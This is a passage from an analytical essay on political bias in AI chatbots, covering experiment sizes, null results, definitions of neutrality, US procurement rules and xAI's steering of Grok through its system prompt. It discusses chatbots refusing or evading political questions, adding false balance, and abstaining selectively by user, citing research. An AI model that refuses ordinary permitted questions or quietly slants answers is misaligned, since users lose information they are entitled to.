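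Most of those people presumably found out in time or voted anyway. Wrong deadlines also aren't a political lean, since they would reduce both parties' votes. They would change the margin only if one side's supporters relied on chatbots more or were more easily put off. Still, the comparison suggests that factual accuracy about voting could affect turnout more than a slight slant does.

### How large an experiment would have to be

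Suppose researchers use the simple two-group design to find out whether a default chatbot moves the vote by half a point among the people who use it. If the true difference between the groups is $d$, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{3.92}{d^2}.$$

The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when people are evenly split, and the 2 accounts for random variation in both groups. The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from asking for 80% *power*, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect of size $d$.

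For half a point, $d$ is 0.005 and each group needs about 157,000 people, compared with about 39,000 for one point. Halving the effect quadruples the size of the experiment, so small effects quickly become too expensive to detect.

Detecting a true effect of half a point four times in five takes about 157,000 people, roughly twice the 77,000 needed for a margin of error of half a point. With 77,000, an experiment would detect the effect only about half the time, because chance pushes the estimate below the half-point threshold for detection as often as above it.

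Researchers need fewer people if they ask how each person intends to vote before the conversation as well as after it. If the two answers correlate at $R$, the required group size is multiplied by $1 - R^2$. For a presidential race, where few voters change their minds within an hour, $R$ might be 0.9, which would cut the group size needed to detect a half-point shift from 157,000 to about 30,000. For an obscure ballot measure, where people are partly guessing, $R$ might be 0.5, and the group would still need about 118,000 people.

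| People in each group | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | Same, with prior answers correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 39,000 | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |
| 157,000 | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |

Such experiments are expensive but possible. The British study of 707 policy issues recruited nearly 77,000 people, enough to detect a one-point effect between two groups even without participants' prior answers. It instead used them to compare many kinds of steered chatbot, which was sensible when nobody knew what made chatbots persuasive.

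Paying people to talk to a chatbot measures its effect on users, though, not on the electorate. An experiment that changed the chatbot for a random half of all voters, most of whom never ask it about politics, would have to detect the small scenario's shift of 0.04 points. Each group would need about 24.5 million people. Even Facebook's turnout experiment, with its 61 million users, was too small once it was limited to people whose voting records the researchers could find.

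### What the null result rules out

In their revised experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues found no detectable effect when chatbots were not told to take sides (odds ratio 0.98, interval 0.82 to 1.17). They do not report the interval in percentage points, which we would need to compare it with an election margin.

The study reports its combined result as both an odds ratio of 1.48 and a shift of 3.5 points, which allows a rough conversion between the two. Odds ratios multiply, so the conversion uses their logarithms. The natural logarithm of 1.48 is 0.39, and 3.5 divided by 0.39 is about 8.9 points per unit. The ends of the interval, 0.82 and 1.17, have logarithms of −0.20 and 0.16, so the interval runs from roughly −1.8 to +1.4 points, where a plus sign means movement towards the side the model had taken in the earlier survey.

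This conversion is approximate. For the effect of steering, it turns an odds ratio of 3.36 into 10.8 points, close to the study's figure of 10.6. But the result depends on how firmly people's minds are made up. If every participant had been evenly torn, the same odds ratios would correspond to a range of about −5 to +4 points, so the interval could be wider on questions that people know little about.

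The interval is narrower than an experiment with 1,523 people would normally produce, partly because everyone considered four topics, which gave the researchers 6,072 answers. In 391 of the conversations assigned across all the conditions, the participant typed nothing during the three minutes. Leaving those out gives an odds ratio of 1.02 for the uninstructed chatbots, or about +0.2 points by the same conversion, so including them had not masked a large effect.

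The comparisons that could detect a lean shared by all the models are no more precise than the main one. By the same conversion, the interval is about −1.9 to +1.4 points for models on the conservative side and about −1.8 to +1.6 for models on the liberal side, where negative values mean movement towards the liberal position. Both intervals are consistent with a shared push of one point in either direction.

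Suppose the true effect on votes were at the very top of the main interval, 1.4 points. This treats a change of mind about a policy as a changed vote, so it is generous to the worry. The formula then gives the largest shift in the margin that the experiment leaves open:

| Voters reached | A third of the effect lasts | All of the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.07 points | 0.22 points |
| 40% | 0.37 points | 1.12 points |

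The null result limits how large the effect is likely to be, but how worrying the remaining uncertainty is depends heavily on which survey is right. If about 8% of voters ask chatbots, even an effect at the top of the interval that never faded would fall just short of Georgia's 0.24-point margin, so only closer contests would be at risk. If about 40% do, the same effect could reverse Georgia's result even after fading by two-thirds, and Wisconsin's too if it didn't fade at all. A better count of these voters would narrow the uncertainty as much as a larger experiment would.

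The bound covers a single conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of repeated conversations might add up. If ten conversations over a campaign each added a tenth of a point and none of it faded, the total would be one point, but no single-session experiment of a realistic size would detect the effect of one conversation. It is equally possible that the second conversation adds almost nothing because the person has already heard the argument.

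A chatbot's effect can therefore be too small for an experiment to distinguish from chance and still be large enough to decide a close election. A study with a margin of error of 1.6 points would probably miss a one-point effect. If the chatbot reached 40% of voters and a third of that effect remained, it would still move the margin by 0.27 points, slightly more than the gap in Georgia.

None of this is evidence that the effect exists. The interval that includes +1.4 points also includes zero and −1.8, which would mean that people move away from what the chatbot tells them, and the best single estimate is within a fifth of a point of zero. By the same arithmetic, yard signs or newspaper horoscopes might decide an election, since nobody has run an experiment large enough to rule out an effect of a tenth of a point for those either. A case for a real effect needs a positive finding. For default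 chatbots discussing candidates, the closest is still the study by Potter and colleagues, whose comparison group is doubtful.

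## The case that worries about neutrality are overstated

The lack of a clear positive finding would not surprise researchers who thought from the start that people were exaggerating AI's danger to elections. Their case rests largely on how rarely anything changes a person's vote. Other critics accept that chatbots could influence people but doubt that neutrality is a sensible remedy.

### The elections of 2024

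Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that politicians' own lies and broken norms mattered far more than AI in the 2023 and 2024 elections. Nearly half of the world's population had a chance to vote in those elections, and one commentator had predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon", which Simon and Altay argue did not happen.

Simon and Altay expect this to hold in later elections too. People often form party loyalties early in life and judge new information by them. Campaigns and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, although studies of campaign contact and advertising keep finding effects near zero. Simon and Altay also cite an experiment that removed political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. It found no effect on turnout, on how people felt about the candidates or on what they knew about politics.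 Commercial advertising does little better, since spending 1% more on it typically raises sales by about 0.1%.

Simon and Altay's *Generative AI and elections*, an extract from the same paper, identifies attention as the main bottleneck. Voters already see more campaign messages than they can take in, and a fake video changes no votes if nobody watches it. Much of the AI content of 2024 wasn't meant to fool anyone. According to Reason's *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reviewed 78 examples and found no deceptive intent in 39 of them. For instance, one Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to read his messages. The other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each to make without AI.

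All this counts heavily against the predictions of catastrophe, but it applies less to an assistant that people choose to consult. A campaign has to interrupt people, whereas a chatbot's users come with their own questions. Nobody had to compete for the attention of Adam Johnson, the West Virginian who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He already used it for meal planning and job hunting, according to NPR. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes the difficulty of getting many people to engage with political chatbots as a substantial limit on the chatbots' influence. That is a serious obstacle for a campaign with its own chatbot, but a smaller one for an assistant that a billion people already use.

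The 2024 elections are also a poor test. In a survey of six countries that year, which Simon and Altay cite, 24% of people had used generative AI to get information, but only 5% had used it to get the latest news. If default chatbots had moved the margin by a tenth of a point, nobody could have detected it in the results, because nobody knows precisely enough what they would otherwise have been.

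When Simon and Altay discuss chatbots as sources of information, they mostly consider factual errors. They argue that friends and relatives get things wrong too, and people cope without greatly changing their politics. The comparison doesn't work for a shared lean, because a person's friends err in different directions, while a chatbot's answers to millions of people may all err in the same one. Simon and Altay are more cautious about one-sided answers, writing that nobody has yet confirmed the worry empirically but that such effects could harm democratic life even without much influence on elections. Their disagreement with the scale argument is therefore narrower than their title suggests. Their point about party loyalty is strong for a presidential race but much weaker for a ballot measure.

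In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that chatbots can persuade people but worries more about careless use of AI eroding trust in governments and the news media, and about elected leaders who violate the rule of law. Simon and Altay, in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, also point to poorly regulated campaign money and electoral authorities that lose their independence. They may well be right that these dangers are greater, but a smaller danger can still justify an inexpensive check, and auditing a chatbot takes little away from efforts to protect an electoral commission.

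### Switching, doubting and checking

People can also protect themselves. Simon expects them to discount answers they disagree with and to limit their exposure to chatbots they distrust, as they already do with politicians and newspapers. Emily McHenry, a New Jersey voter quoted in Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), says she would start with a chatbot but check other sources. David Rand, who worked on the experiments with presidential candidates, recommends asking several models the same question and having them explain any differences.

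These habits work best when people can see the slant. Marketplace's reporter asked Claude about a California ballot measure on campaign finance and got plenty of useful information. But Claude summed up the measure as a way to give candidates more funding choices, while the reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was about the influence of big money in politics. A reader new to the subject would have had little reason to suspect anything was missing.

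Switching chatbots helps less if the alternatives share the lean. Brookings tested Truth Search, the chatbot of the conservative social network Truth Social. Its answers cited a handful of conservative outlets, but it scored on the liberal side of both scales of the Political Compass Test, probably because it relies on the search company Perplexity, which draws on a much wider range of sources. A conservative who switched to Truth Search to escape a liberal lean might get similar answers with different citations.

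Users can leave a slanted chatbot, just as viewers can leave a slanted news channel, but the risk of losing them limits a heavy slant more than a slight one. Even open distrust is only a partial defence, since ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its persuasive effect on people who had read a strong warning about its bias.

### When the evidence favours one side

A chatbot can also appear to lean politically because its answers are accurate. If one party's supporters hold a particular false belief more often, accurate answers will contradict them more often, and an audit may record this as bias. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites research in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. Scale would be an advantage if an assistant did this for everyone who asked, because it would spread accurate beliefs as widely as it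 spreads any lean.

Hendrik Heuer, a German AI researcher, finds it reassuring that chatbots persuade people largely through information, because this could improve political debate (quoted in heise online, *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*). Treating political viewpoints equally can also make answers worse. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the quality of the available information may differ by viewpoint, so a developer who pursues neutrality may have to include misinformation.

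But if accuracy explained the whole lean, chatbots would contradict each side wherever it is wrong. Most academic economists reject the claim that rent control is beneficial, which is more popular on the left, and the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves, which is more popular on the right. The audits found a left lean on most topics, including some that evidence alone cannot settle, such as the death penalty.

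Most political questions combine facts and values. Suppose everyone agrees that a rent control law would save current tenants $100 million and cost future renters $120 million by discouraging construction. (The figures are invented.) Let $w$ be the weight someone gives to a dollar saved by a current tenant, compared with a dollar lost by a future one. That person should support the law if

$$100w > 120,$$

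which means if $w$ is greater than 1.2. Someone who thinks losing a home is much worse than failing to find one might set $w$ at 1.5 and support the law. Someone who counts every dollar equally would oppose it. Neither has made a factual mistake.

Economists can help a chatbot get the 100 and the 120 right, but they have no special authority on what $w$ should be, so a chatbot that treats $w = 1$ as the obvious choice has taken a side. The argument from accuracy can therefore justify a lean that comes from the facts, but not from the weights.

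Accuracy and bias are harder to separate in real answers. Every sentence may be true while the selection favours one side, as in the answer on the death penalty that never mentioned victims' families. Experts can also be wrong, and a chatbot that adopts their mistake passes it on to all its users. A better audit would score factual questions against the evidence and test only questions of value for balance. A single score for both lets sceptics attribute the whole lean to accuracy and critics attribute it all to bias.

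Developers already seem to treat settled questions differently from contested ones. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, using scripted users who were identical except for their politics. Each user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked about a topic and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On climate change and Nazism, five of the systems held the same position for every user. On abortion, the systems differed widely in whether they took a position and for which users.

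### Neutral by whose standard?

Fisher and Appel's team, several of whose members also ran the experiment with secretly slanted chatbots, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. The midpoint between left and right isn't neutral, because moderates have a political position too. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, and even hearing everyone out rests on values such as tolerance. Neutrality would also be hard to verify, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and outsiders can't fully know a developer's intentions.

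Technical obstacles also include biased training data and random variation in a model's answers, though the random variation hardly matters at scale.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways developers can still approximate neutrality. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". The first four approaches in the table apply to individual answers, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the systems people use.

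| Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | declining to answer | frustrates users, and creates a bias if only one side's questions get refusals |
| Avoidance | giving a related reply that does not answer the question | may confuse users or still hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | presenting all reasonable viewpoints | someone must decide what is reasonable, and answers get long |
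| Output transparency | labelling a slanted answer as slanted | the answer can still influence people |
| Uniform neutrality | treating all users and political topics alike | leaves little room for personal advice |
| Reflective neutrality | mirroring the user's own politics | may reinforce what the user already thinks |
| System transparency | publishing a system's known leans | the leans remain |
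| Neutrality through diversity | having many systems with different leans | contradictory answers may confuse users |

No developer could adopt all of these forms of neutrality, since uniform and reflective neutrality contradict each other. Some would also leave a shared lean in place. Reflective neutrality, for example, would give users different answers depending on their party, as ChatGPT's memory seems to, without removing the lean that all the answers share.

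Neutrality through diversity has a less obvious gap. Fisher and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Var}\left(\{M_i(x)\}_{i=1}^{n}\right) > k,$$

where $M_i(x)$ is model $i$'s answer to question $x$ and $k$ is a chosen threshold. But variance measures how much the models differ from one another, not whether they are balanced overall. Three equally popular assistants that lean 2, 6 and 10 points to the left are diverse, yet their average lean is still 6 points to the left. Fisher and colleagues recognise that most current models lean liberal and that the diverse market they have in mind does not yet exist, but their formula alone would not reveal the problem.

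Without a perfect definition of neutrality, an auditor can still find out whether a new version of a model leans further left than the old one, or whether a model puts equal effort into matching requests from two parties. A definition matters more when a developer has to choose a target. For example, essays for and against a carbon tax probably deserve equal effort, while essays affirming and denying the Holocaust do not. The argument that perfect neutrality is impossible is a good reason to stop promising it, but it does not show that a lean is harmless or cannot be reduced.

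### What restraint costs

The simplest way to make a chatbot look neutral is to limit its answers about politics. Johnson told ChatGPT that when he had raised politics before, the only reply he got was that it couldn't help. That reply hurts voters most in races such as those for county commission, where there may be little else to read.

Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, wants to keep such advice accessible while reducing its harms. The Dutch data protection authority warned voters against using chatbots for voting advice after finding that they vastly over-recommended two of 15 parties in the 2025 parliamentary election. Before the municipal elections of March 2026, it found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones, apparently because they had less information about the local parties. So chatbots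 may be least able to help in local elections, where voters may need help most.

Restraint can also produce false balance, by giving weak claims the same standing as strong ones. When Fisher and colleagues tested several older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented multiple viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers about rights in the UN's human rights declaration. The researchers judged that these questions called for a direct answer, and they used GPT-4o to classify the responses. Even with those caveats, the result shows that presenting multiple viewpoints, which suits a topic like tax policy, can produce strange answers when a model does it for every topic.

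A cautious chatbot may be more cautious with some users than with others. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, Google's Gemma took no position with any user. Claude took one with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else, though it did not move toward their views. Timoneda counts any reply that takes no position as a refusal, so a refusal could still include information. All six systems would agree with users about pineapple on pizza, which suggests that their restraint on abortion was a policy rather than an inability to express a view.

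### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Once neutrality becomes a requirement, governments may want to define it. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which restricts federal purchases of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the models the government buys must be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

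Under the order, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). That example comes from one side of American politics. Brookings notes that the order's broad definition of ideological bias also covers unconscious bias and systemic racism. How much of either exists is partly a factual question, so treating the concepts as bias could conflict with the order's requirement that models be truthful.

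The order also does little about accidental leans. It bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. An unintended lean would not break that rule, even if it reached every federal employee.

The rules for carrying out the order are milder than its title. The White House budget office issued them on 11 December 2025 in a memo from its director to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Kraus, 2025) describes them as transparency requirements. According to CDO Magazine, vendors can use documents such as training summaries and evaluation scores to show that they comply, and agencies should not ask for a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.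 *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (Axios, 2025) notes that the guidance uses the word "woke" only when naming the order.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Government Executive (2025) reported that they also have to review existing contracts and modify those that don't meet the new principles. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (Crowell & Moring, 2025) warns vendors to study the new clauses, because they could lose a contract if they don't comply. The guidance is due to lapse on 11 December 2027, according to *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* (Digital Policy Alert).

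As written, these rules concern documentation more than censorship, and some resemble the system transparency that Fisher and colleagues recommend. But a company that fears losing federal business has a reason to guess what officials would consider biased. It may also find it easier to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for the government, in which case a purchasing rule would also affect the public. Companies clearly have this incentive, but its effect remains unproven, since Brookings found no shift to the right in mainstream chatbots other than Grok.

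### When someone changes the instructions

Worrying about accidental leans could distract people from deliberate ones. Whoever controls a widely used model can change its political answers for all its users at once, and in experiments, chatbots deliberately steered toward a political view changed people's opinions much more reliably than chatbots left on their default settings.

In June 2025 a user of X complained that Grok was too progressive after it answered that violence by right-wing Americans tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Elon Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In early July xAI changed the system prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI now instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect"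 views that it could substantiate. According to one user, Grok then answered that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

*The New York Times* tested the effect of Grok's instructions by asking it 41 political questions under system prompts xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the results. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but associated the left with more violent incidents when given the July prompt. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right, especially on the economy and government. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*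 (2025). A business version without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

The comparison is good evidence that the instructions affected the answers, though it doesn't show whether the answers affected anyone's vote. It also shows that xAI's control was crude. Many answers moved the wrong way from Musk's point of view, and after Grok praised Adolf Hitler in early July, xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt.

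A subtler change could be harder to detect. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservative ones. The average position stayed the same, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed the change. Advertisers, as well as owners, might want to steer a chatbot. Erikson notes that OpenAI is testing advertisements in ChatGPT and warns that chatbots could include sponsored political content in their answers.

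Whether steering is the larger danger depends on how likely it is as well as how strong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an accidental lean is certain to move users by 0.1 points, while steering would move them by two points but has only a one-in-twenty chance of happening. The expected movement is 0.1 points in both cases. Steering could still be worse, because someone doing it deliberately can target the closest contest in the last week of the campaign.

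Regular testing by outsiders would help with both dangers. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tried a method for detecting ideological bias on the system prompt that xAI publishes for Grok 4, using a second version of the prompt written to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method can work on long, realistic prompts. The paper tried only one such change, so it is unclear whether the method would detect a much fainter slant.

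### Do high stakes justify silence?

The scale argument gives developers a good reason to look for political leans and reduce them. They don't have to wait for proof that a lean has changed votes, because one-sided answers are a fault regardless. Refusing to discuss politics needs a separate justification, since a refusal also affects everyone who asks.

Suppose $n$ people ask a political question. Let $b$ be the average benefit of the information they get and $h$ the average harm the lean does to them. Let $C$ be the expected harm to society as a whole, for instance if the lean changes who wins an election. The value of answering, compared with refusing, is

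$$V = n(b-h) - C.$$

A larger audience multiplies both the benefit ($b$) and the harm ($h$) to individual users, so scale alone does not make a useful answer harmful. Silence is better only if the wider harm, $C$, outweighs everything users gain. It could, because the election result also affects people who never ask the chatbot. But correcting the lean reduces both $h$ and $C$ while preserving most of $b$, so it will usually be better than silence if the developer can do it.

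A chatbot should still hold back on some questions. If someone asks whom to vote for without describing any priorities, a recommendation gives them little information and could add to a shared lean. A chatbot should also be cautious with questions about how to vote, because its answers may be wrong. In October's tests of real voters' questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about voting one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten, according to NPR. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used its API, but the researchers say they got comparable results through the website. Simon and Altay suggest standard replies to important questions such as the date of an election, and a chatbot could easily add a link to the local election office.

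Neither case justifies refusing to explain a ballot measure or compare candidates' records. In Johnson's later conversation, ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. On immigration, it listed four positions Senator Shelley Moore Capito had supported. It had found less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and told Johnson so instead of assuming she held the usual Democratic views.
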